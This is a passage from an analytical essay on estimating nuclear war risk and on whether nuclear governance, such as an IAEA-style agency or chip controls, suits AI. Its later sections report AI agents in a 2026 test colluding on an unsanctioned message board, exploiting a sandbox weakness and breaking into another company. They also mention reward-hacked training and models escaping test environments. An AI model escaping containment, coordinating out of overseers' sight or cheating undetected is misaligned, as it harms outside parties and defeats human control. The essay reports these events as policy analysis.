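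*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the rule typically overestimates the chance of anything unprecedented. It also points out that the count should start when the event first becomes possible, and that a war between nuclear powers needs two of them. Starting in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, only raises the answer from 1.2% to 1.3%. But the rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year of the count, which is far too high. It also gives all-out nuclear war the same 1.2% as nuclear use of any size, since neither has happened in 81 years, although all-out war must be the rarer of the two.

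When Baum, de Neufville and Barrett wrote *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), someone could instead have counted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one nuclear war in 72 years, or a 1 in 72 chance per year. They reject that figure as an estimate of the present risk. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. The risk also rises and falls with relations between states, so an average over the past may not fit a given future year.

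### What near misses add

Counting the years without nuclear war gives 1962 the same weight as any other year. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, compares the record to a coin that has always landed on the safe side but has sometimes teetered on its edge first. Each teetering toss is a reason to think the coin is less heavily weighted towards safety. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba after finding Soviet missiles there, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he was right, the risk from that crisis alone, averaged over the 81-year record, was 0.4% to 0.6% a year. But Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, which might have stayed conventional, and *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) questions how serious the threat was.

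On 27 October, near the end of the crisis, US Navy ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its officers could not tell whether war had begun. In the best-known account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. The submarine's communications officer later said, however, that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain, and that there had been some danger of an accident but they had never come close to launching on purpose. Baum and colleagues report that the sources also conflict on whether the officers had authority to fire without orders from Moscow.

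In 1983, a single Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether a missile warning was real. On the night of 25 September, his screens showed five American missiles on their way, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016). He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's story is often cited in arguments about AI. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, use it to argue for keeping people in control of nuclear decisions, and write that a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain" had he followed protocol. They give no evidence for that. Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the report, and the country's leaders would have had to order an attack.

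In January 1995 a false alarm did reach Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Russian radar picked up a rocket off Norway that flew like a submarine-launched missile, possibly one meant to blind Russian radar with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorise a launch. The Russians stood down when satellites detected no further missiles. The rocket was for weather research, and Norway had given notice of the launch, but nobody had told the radar technicians.

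Baum and colleagues collected 60 such incidents, including these three and one from a night in 1962, when a bear at an air defence site in Minnesota set off an alarm that sent nuclear bombers in Wisconsin towards the runway. They call their list incomplete. It probably over-represents the United States, which is relatively open about its mistakes, and the B-59 incident "only came to light many years later", according to AFP's *Nuclear belligerence* (2022). In a chapter on estimating the risk of nuclear use, Bennett treats the number of known close calls as at best a lower bound on the true number.

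Discovering another near miss doesn't necessarily mean that nuclear war is more likely than we thought, because that incident also ended without a war. If the 60 incidents had carried an average chance of 1% of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 55%. At 5% each, it would have been under 5%. If historians found another 540 incidents, the average chance per incident would have to be much lower to make avoiding war as likely. A long list of near misses is good evidence that crises and false alarms happen often, but the absence of war limits how dangerous the typical one can have been.

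### Luck or working safeguards

Historians draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London research institute Chatham House, argued that deterrence isn't the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war. In several cases individuals had averted disaster, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, goes further in *The unbearable lightness of luck*. He argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and that people have failed to learn from past crises how little anyone could predict or control. Leaders who believe they managed a crisis when they actually got lucky may be readier to risk the next one.

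The French strategist Bruno Tertrais takes the opposite view. His review of the alleged crises and technical incidents, *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The false alarm of 9 November 1979 supports his view. A technician loaded a training tape into a live computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. American missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off, but radar and satellites showed nothing, and the officers assessing the threat ended their conference after six minutes. A State Department official nevertheless wrote in a memo, later declassified, that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

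In 1979 and 1995 the system had a second source of information and people used it, so it is reasonable to call those cases working safeguards. Petrov's case, in 1983, is harder to classify. His judgement was a safeguard too if nine in ten Soviet duty officers would have done the same, even if the rules did not provide for it, but if only one in ten would have, the world was lucky that he was on duty. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The level of tension also matters, because Russia had much less reason to expect an attack in 1995 than the Soviet Union had in 1983. A later Chatham House study compares the two incidents partly for that reason.

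The dispute looks less stark in numbers. Someone who thinks we have been lucky might put the average chance of an incident leading to nuclear war at 1%, while someone who trusts the safeguards might put it at 0.1%. There have been sixty incidents in about seventy years, a little under one a year, so these estimates imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.8% and 0.08%. The chance of getting through all sixty without a nuclear war would be 55% on the higher estimate and 94% on the lower one, so our survival favours the safeguards, but not by enough to settle the matter.

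Researchers have therefore tried to model the steps that lead to war. In 2008, Hellman estimated the yearly chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia by multiplying four numbers: the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban one (0.06), the chance that such an event becomes a crisis (about a third), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. He used a range of 10% to 50% for each of the last two. The result is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. *Less Hollywood More Car Crash*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, reports the same range. The whole 25-fold spread comes from the last two numbers, which have no historical data behind them. The first two are also uncertain because they come from only three events.

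False alarms need a different chain. In the American system, an alarm automatically starts one conference, whose members can pass it up to a second and then to a third that briefs the president. The risk of war is the rate of alarms multiplied by the chance of passing each stage and the chance that the president then orders a launch. Baum and colleagues put both kinds of chain into one model:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that one leads to "retaliation").

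They divide this into 14 scenarios. Six begin with a war or crisis that escalates, on purpose or by accident. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that an enemy has attacked it, after a false alarm or a nuclear explosion that was not an act of war. Deterrence should work best in the three scenarios in which leaders escalate deliberately. The other 11 all involve some kind of mistake, but some scenarios may be more likely than others. International tension raises all four terms of the formula, because it produces more threats and false alarms and makes leaders readier to act on either. Baum and colleagues did not fill in the probabilities, because that would have required judging how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about.

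*What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2013) put the chance of nuclear war during the previous 66 years above 50%, or a little over 1% a year. Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters and estimated the risk at about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The second figure falls within Hellman's range for roughly the same outcome. Near-miss research has not moved the estimate far from the one given by Laplace's crude rule, but it has identified problems governments can work on, such as notice of a rocket launch failing to reach the radar crew.

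### The anthropic shadow

A large enough war would have left nobody to compile its history, which Baum and colleagues give as another reason to think the historical record makes the risk look too low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed the argument, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Observers can only exist on a planet where no catastrophe has wiped out their ancestors, so the disasters they find in its past are an unrepresentative sample.

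Their example is easiest to follow with a thousand planets like Earth. Suppose that over some long period each planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and that its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Five hundred planets have no eruption. Five hundred have one, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. People who took that 9% as the risk would underestimate the true figure of 50% by a factor of 5.5. In general, where P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

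(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of an event that would certainly kill everyone. They prefer evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived, such as a telescope survey of asteroids instead of a count of craters.

For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figures in the tournament imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction, so Q is about 0.98. With P at 50% again, the factor is 1.01, which means the shadow would hide about 1% of the risk. It would hide none of the risk of smaller nuclear wars. If India and Pakistan had destroyed a few of each other's cities, billions of people would remember it, so we can take the absence of such a war from the historical record at face value.

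A defender of the argument could reply that we should count people as well as planets. In the worst of the wars that Xia and colleagues modelled, most of humanity starves, so a typical person is much more likely to be living in a world that avoided such a war. This makes the shadow considerably larger, but only for the biggest wars, and only if a person should reason as though drawn at random from everyone who might have existed, which philosophers dispute.

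Some critics reject the shadow even for extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that it biases estimates taken from the historical record, and EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page lists objections going back to 2022. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, each with a 1% chance of extinction, and 1,000 dangerous ones, each with a 50% chance, and we don't know which kind we live on. Afterwards, about 990 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones still have inhabitants, so survivors are right to give odds of about two to one that their planet is safe. Those on dangerous planets will be too optimistic, but they are outnumbered. Survival can therefore be evidence of safety even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The evidence is weak in this example because half of the dangerous planets survive too.

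### Earlier warnings of doom

Sceptics often place fears about AI in a long line of failed prophecies. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that critics have mocked artificial superintelligence as yet another apocalyptic fantasy, in a tradition that comes from mysticism, fiction, cults and commercial interests. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal say they have no special knowledge of AI, but draw on careers spent separating real environmental risks from what they call the environmental movement's "anti-technology apocalypticism". That work taught them that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. The historian Francis Gavin makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. His critique of "nuclear alarmism", *How Dangerous?* (2020), suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably in 1962.

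This argument also rests on a run of non-events, so Laplace's rule applies to it. Suppose we agreed on a list of twenty serious warnings of human extinction, all of them wrong. The rule would give the next one a 1/22 chance of being right, or 4.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 14%. To get down to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, we would need about 260 failed warnings, all as credible as the present one. The rule overestimates the probability of unprecedented events here too, so 4.5% is not a serious estimate of the risk from AI. The calculation only shows that a list of past mistakes can't justify much confidence by itself, so a sceptic also needs to know why the warnings failed.

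The list also depends on who draws it up. Failed prophecies are memorable, and people collect them for entertainment. A warning that came true, or that led people to act in time, soon stops looking like a prophecy of doom. Four cases show how differently warnings can turn out:

- **Wrong.** Biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people, but nothing like that number, largely because farmers grew much more food.
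- **Right.** Virologists warned for years that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic, and in 2020 one did, killing many millions.
- **Heeded.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Scientists found a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer has begun to recover.
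- **Unclear.** Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong. The repairs were probably part of the reason, but countries that had done much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the alarm was excessive.

The ozone disaster never came because people acted on the warning, so the warning shouldn't count as a false alarm. But when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it didn't necessarily prevent it. To judge whether they did, we can check whether the warning changed anything and whether places that ignored it suffered. The warning about the year-2000 computer bug does worse on this test than the ozone warning.

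Early predictions of nuclear war are harder to judge. Avey (2023) recalls that many people at the start of the nuclear age expected the world to fall quickly into nuclear war unless it banned the bomb or brought it under international control. Neither the ban nor the war happened, so the prediction failed as stated. But states did accept partial controls, and by the calculation above, a risk of 1% a year would still have left us a 44% chance of getting this far. The people who said war was nearly certain were wrong, but those who said the danger was serious may have been right. Similarly, if the risk from AI is 10%, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens, so its absence wouldn't show that the people who gave that estimate were wrong.

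None of the warnings on the list that came true was about human extinction, and no list will ever include such a case, because nobody would be left to write it. Its absence is still some evidence, as survival is on the imaginary planets. If warnings of extinction were usually right, we would almost certainly not be here. But the world would look nearly the same to us whether 1% or 5% of them were right.

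### Which class AI belongs to

The result depends mostly on which earlier cases count as similar. If warnings about AI are grouped with all prophecies of the end of the world, they have hundreds of predecessors, all of which were wrong. If they are grouped only with warnings that specialists gave about their own field, there are far fewer predecessors, and their record is mixed. People who fear AI prefer to compare it with the arrival of a more capable species or society among less capable ones, a kind of event with an alarming record.

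Eden objects to the first class because critics who use it often attack a film plot. He writes that in the academic literature the danger comes from a system that is indifferent to people, and that hardly anyone expects a machine that hates them. He also complains that talk of cults delegitimises the debate. He has a point about the films, but he is a partisan, and his report comes from a think tank founded to study disruptive AI. He mentions that nobody in a 2009 conference session on the subject argued for ignoring the risks, but few people who dismissed the subject would have submitted a paper to that session.

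It is more useful to ask why each warning didn't come true and whether the same thing would protect us from AI. Ehrlich was wrong because farmers and families adapted over decades. Such adaptation would also help against AI that improves slowly and causes visible harm along the way, but much less against a system that becomes dangerous within months. A few physicists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others calculated that it wouldn't, but no accepted theory allows a similar check on superintelligence. Leaders have avoided nuclear war partly because they feared retaliation. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) says deterrence "has to get credit" but can't explain the record alone. A terrorist or a misaligned AI might not fear retaliation.

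### A technology that changes every year

Both arguments from history assume that the future danger resembles the past one. For nuclear weapons this is roughly true. Arsenals and warning systems have changed, but a warhead does much the same damage now as it did in 1970, and the risk comes from keeping the weapons year after year. Bostrom and others call this a state risk, which grows the longer a dangerous condition lasts. Loss of control over superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, which people face once, as they go through a change. Surviving the years before that change is therefore very little evidence that people will survive the change itself.

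Laplace's rule therefore fails for AI. If the count starts in 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence", seventy years without an AI catastrophe give an estimated risk of 1.4% a year. If it starts with ChatGPT in late 2022, nearly four years give about 17% a year, with an upper bound of over 50%. Neither estimate is reliable, because the AI of 1956 could not have caused a catastrophe and the AI of 2022 differs greatly from today's.

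Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk began at 0.01% and doubled every year. The total risk over the first five years would be about 0.3%, so almost every observer would have seen no catastrophe and felt reassured. In the tenth year alone, the risk would be about 5%. Progress in safety could instead make the annual risk fall, as it did with turbojets, an example LeCun often cites. The years so far without a catastrophe are almost equally likely on either assumption, so we can't use them to tell whether the risk is rising or falling.

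The nuclear record applies best to AI-driven war, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would involve the same arsenals and many of the same people. A risk of around 1% a year is a reasonable starting estimate for such a war, and the estimate should rise or fall with AI's effect on the nuclear system. The record applies poorly to an engineered pandemic, and hardly at all to an AI system that resists correction.

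AI developers may learn more from near misses than from the record of survival. Bennett notes that airlines and anaesthetists have greatly reduced their accidents by studying incidents, which works because incidents in those fields are frequent and easy to identify. AI developers now have incidents to study too. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Breakthrough Journal essay attributes the break-in to impossible tasks, training that rewarded undetected cheating, a badly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. It finds no sign that the agents had a will of their own, and compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something fails. That is a fair reading of the cause, but the failure reached a real company outside the test, and the agents in the next similar test will be more capable.

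## Check which features the conclusion depends on

In 2023 Bill Gates argued that people could manage AI much as they had managed nuclear weapons. That follows only if AI shares the features that made nuclear weapons manageable. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) charted ten features that both technologies have and ten that only AI has. They concluded that the differences matter more, even though the two lists are equally long.

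### A test for analogies

In an argument from analogy, we infer that because two things are alike in some known respects, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because, like the earth, they orbit the sun, spin on an axis and in several cases have moons. The similarities were real, but Reid hadn't shown that any of them was the reason for life on earth, so adding more of the same kind would not have strengthened his argument much.

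In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions to deal with this problem. The known similarities must be causally related to the feature we want to infer, and the two cases must not differ in any essential property. But which differences are essential depends on the argument, so Paul Bartha's later version starts from the particular conclusion. He requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the familiar case. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case or whether a critical difference prevents it.

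Judges reason this way when they apply precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a ginger beer maker was liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The maker was liable because it could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A court later extended the ruling to an engineering firm whose bad repairs made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing in common. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects.

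Someone who argues from nuclear history has to identify what produced the result there and show that AI has it too. A critic has to show that a difference between the two cases affects the conclusion, since most differences don't.

Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, guessed that lightning would also be attracted to metal points, as laboratory electricity was, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." People who want nuclear-style inspections for AI are sometimes only suggesting that the idea is worth investigating. That suggestion needs much less support than a prediction that inspections would work.

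### Seven differences

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly draw on the differences below. Model weights (first row) are the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | A conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key ingredient | Scarce uranium or plutonium | Scarce chips, but weights that anyone can copy | Control of supplies will stop the spread |
| Uses | Weapons and a limited civil industry | Nearly every industry | States will accept tight limits |
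| Makers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Agreements between governments will be enough |
| Value to a state | Jumps with the first bomb | Rises with capability | A treaty can forbid possession |
| Behaviour | Waits for an order | Can plan and act | Guarding it against outsiders makes it safe |
| Theory | Designers can calculate most effects | Developers often can't explain or predict behaviour | Regulators can demand proof of safety in advance |
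| Visibility | Tests and production leave physical traces | Data centres are visible, but their work isn't | Inspectors can catch cheats |

These differences concern how people could control AI. They have little bearing on how much harm it could do, except that copyable weights and systems that act by themselves probably make AI more dangerous. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear inspection methods would not work for AI and that there is "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from it. Someone could accept the argument about inspection and be more worried about AI as a result.

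Afina and Lewis contrast AI with what they call the known and quantifiable danger of nuclear weapons, and report that fewer than 100 of these weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. The *Nature Food* study by Xia and colleagues doesn't support that claim, because most of humanity survives in its scenario of a war with 100 weapons.

### Scarce material and copyable weights

A country can't build a nuclear bomb without fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), however good its physicists are. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the non-proliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel only works if its members control something that others can't get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such ingredient. The closest is compute, the specialised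 chips and processing power that people use to train and run AI models.

This is a good objection by Bartha's standard, because Horowitz and Kahn identify what made the nuclear regime work and deny that AI has it. They underestimate how well chips fit the comparison, but they are right about finished models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a company publishes a model's weights, almost nothing can stop them from spreading, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

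Sastry and colleagues favour controlling compute, but in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they also find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. A leaked bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, because whoever had it still needed the nuclear material. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can copy it. The argument that supply controls will keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands therefore fails once a dangerous model's weights are public, though it might still hold for models that nobody has trained yet.

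### Wide use, private makers and missing fear

Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so most countries give up little by accepting strict limits on nuclear technology. They would give up far more by accepting limits on AI in general. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while the AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

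The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less sharp than they suggest. They overlook France's reprocessing of spent fuel for its power stations when they describe reprocessing plutonium as having no peaceful purpose. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4% for a reactor can also enrich it to 90% for a weapon, and reaching 4% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. This overlap is why diplomats have argued over Iran's centrifuges for two decades.

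Governments can therefore control a dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and destructive uses, if they can measure something that distinguishes those uses. For uranium, they measure enrichment. The size of a training run helps distinguish powerful AI models from weak ones, but not peaceful models from harmful ones. A rule based on size could still avoid restricting most people. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would mostly exempt small-scale computing. This makes the limits cheaper and more acceptable, but it also exempts small models that turn out to be dangerous.

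Companies make most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. Governments license and inspect many privately owned nuclear power stations and chemical plants, so private ownership does not by itself rule out inspection. Commercial incentives are a bigger obstacle, because an AI company earns money by reaching more users, whereas a government gains nothing from giving its warheads to others.

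In War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares an AI company head's power to release a model with the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone. In both cases, she objects to one person making a decision that could harm millions. But the president answers to voters, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors.

The comparison supports her demand for outside checks, because she wants them to limit the harm one person's decision could do, and that concern applies to both. It describes the danger less well. A launched missile kills within half an hour, while the harm from a released model depends on what other people then do with it. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't recall published weights.

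Governments also need a reason to accept the burden of controls. "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that got out of test environments and onto the internet. But according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, the article argues that these incidents are too far from most people's experience, and have done too little damage, to create lasting pressure.

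This difference matters for how soon a treaty is likely, but the bombing of Hiroshima wasn't enough to produce one either. The plan for international control of atomic energy failed within a few years, and the main non-proliferation treaty wasn't signed until 1968.

### A threshold or a gradual rise

Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary, because a country with one crude weapon is in a very different position from a country with none. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as evidence of how much that first weapon matters. The value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity, depends on how good it is and how much of it a country has. A treaty can forbid a state to possess a bomb, but it is hard to say what a treaty forbidding "advanced AI" would require a state to give up.

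However, negotiators have set limits on a continuous scale before. Uranium enrichment ranges from 0.7% to over 90%, and the 2015 agreement with Iran capped it at 3.67%. That limit kept a clear meaning because the physics of uranium doesn't change. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model could be equally precise at first, but it would constrain capabilities less as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

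Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could give its first maker a lasting advantage, which would make its value binary too, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. If superintelligence would give such an advantage, this part of their objection fails for the AI that people who want nuclear-style controls worry about most, though it still applies to ordinary systems used in offices, factories and armies.

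*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's international security centre, CISAC, also rejects a sudden break as the model for AI. It compares today's AI threat to nuclear winter, and warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race.

### Systems that act

The US military uses the word "surety" for keeping its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", which means preventing theft, accidents and unauthorised use. Gibbons argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same surety, and that it will be much harder to achieve. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent can leave the place where people put it. In the July 2026 test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board, sent each other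 over 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. They found a weakness in the sealed environment and used it to get out.

Permissive action links show why this difference matters. These locks prevent anyone without the right code from arming a warhead. Americans shared the technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants to find an equivalent for AI that rivals would be glad to see each other use.

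The analogy with permissive action links works reasonably well for controls on people, such as limits on who can copy a model or ask it about pathogens. It works badly for protection against loss of control, because a sufficiently capable AI system might look for a way around its own restrictions, as the agents in the July test did, and a warhead can't.

Sharing AI safety methods could also be harder. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review, describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the two sides needed more trust when the technology was more complex, because explaining it risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a method for controlling an AI system may well reveal how the system works.

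Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is "not a weapon at all" and that ordinary standards bodies are suited to governing it. They don't include AI's ability to act among their three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, perhaps because it supports a different conclusion. If AI systems can pursue goals against their makers' wishes, the nuclear precedent may be too lax.

### What people can calculate and detect

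Nuclear engineers haven't always understood their own devices. In 1954, American designers expected the Castle Bravo test to produce an explosion of about 6 megatons. It produced 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But physicists could identify the missing reaction and include it in later calculations. AI developers can measure what a model does in tests, but they have no comparable theory for predicting what it will do in a situation they haven't tried.

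This gap affects proposals to regulate AI like nuclear power. Hatz describes a 2024 paper by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues that recommends "affirmative safety", under which developers must show in advance that their risks stay below a set threshold. A reactor designer can show this with the measured failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI developer can't yet do the equivalent for loss of control. A regulator who copied the rule would have to refuse to permit the most capable systems, or accept evidence that the nuclear industry would reject. Some people may support the rule because they want a halt, but they should say so.

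AI development is also easier to keep secret than nuclear weapons development, although both leave signs that outsiders can detect. Seismic stations can pick up an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a state can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium design it dropped on Hiroshima. Inspectors have relied much more on traces of production than on detecting tests. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because of its size and its need for power and cooling, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

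### Learning from a comparison that fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and thinks critics misunderstand the purpose of many of them. Few claim that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for governments to copy nuclear institutions. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, which can help describe a rivalry even where the conditions differ. Others show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously, such as international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activity, which makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss. Still others look for mistakes to avoid.

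For the last of these purposes, a difference between the cases can itself be useful. Toby Ord studied the wartime bomb project and found that Soviet spies got through its extreme security. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't delay safety research until just before they build a powerful system, hoping that secrecy will give them time. If inspectors controlled the bomb by tracking material, we can predict that the same methods will fail for a file that anyone can copy. Hatz counts such findings as lessons in their own right.

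Her reply is correct, but in making it she gives up the claim critics were mainly attacking. Showing where nuclear methods fail is not evidence that AI will turn out as well as nuclear weapons have so far. The 43 works also can't show how often the comparison helps, because Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. That rule would have excluded any writer who studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend.

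The comparison can also do harm, even as a source of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched, because researchers go on collecting facts that fit it. Horowitz and Kahn object that working on an international nuclear-style agency takes time away from more promising measures. They would look to the US Food and Drug Administration, civil aviation standards and the law of the sea for models.

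Those alternatives need the same test. Afina and Lewis also suggest the Food and Drug Administration as a model, with staged releases and audits. Drug trials are informative because a pill works the same way in the trial as it does after it goes on sale. An AI system might behave differently when it can tell people are testing it, and its users can give it tools the testers never considered.

### An IAEA for AI

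The most common proposal for governing AI on the nuclear model is an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-linked body founded in 1957 that inspects civil nuclear sites. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all suggested something like it. Whether the nuclear analogy supports their suggestions depends on how the agency's inspections work.

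A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then check the declaration, much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. For each site, they compare the books with what they find:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

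The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. This is why inspectors also need the seals and cameras.

Material balances can't reveal an undeclared site. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Afina and Lewis call this the exception to an extraordinarily successful record. The agency has since widened its search for hidden activity. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can find minute particles of uranium and measure how enriched they are. A single particle can show that a plant has produced material its owners never reported.

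The IAEA's routine inspections are meant to keep states without nuclear weapons from getting them, and they don't oversee the weapons programmes of states that already have them. An agency on this model could try to stop advanced AI from spreading to new countries. But if the main worry is that a leading laboratory will lose control of its AI, inspectors would have to work inside the leading American and Chinese companies.

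A closer precedent for that is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories. Alan Hickey's study of the treaty, as Hatz describes it, concludes that verification depends on telling forbidden systems from permitted ones. Inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring them. Verifying limits on AI would require a new way to tell models apart, or at least to tell the largest training runs from other work.

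### What inspectors would count

Counting AI models would be pointless, because someone can copy a model without removing the original. Most proposals would count chips instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and to know where the best ones are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the resemblances between chips and nuclear material: both have peaceful and dangerous uses, require large investments to produce, come from concentrated supply chains, and can be counted.

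Chips may be easier to control in two respects. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate nuclear exports, while many of the steps in making advanced chips are each done by a single company. According to Horowitz and Kahn, these companies include TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines that TSMC depends on. Belfield also points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, but chips soon fall behind newer ones, so a state that broke the rules could lose much of its advantage within a few years of being cut off from supplies.

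Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. Inspectors can't weigh plutonium without some error, but they can count chips exactly because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number.

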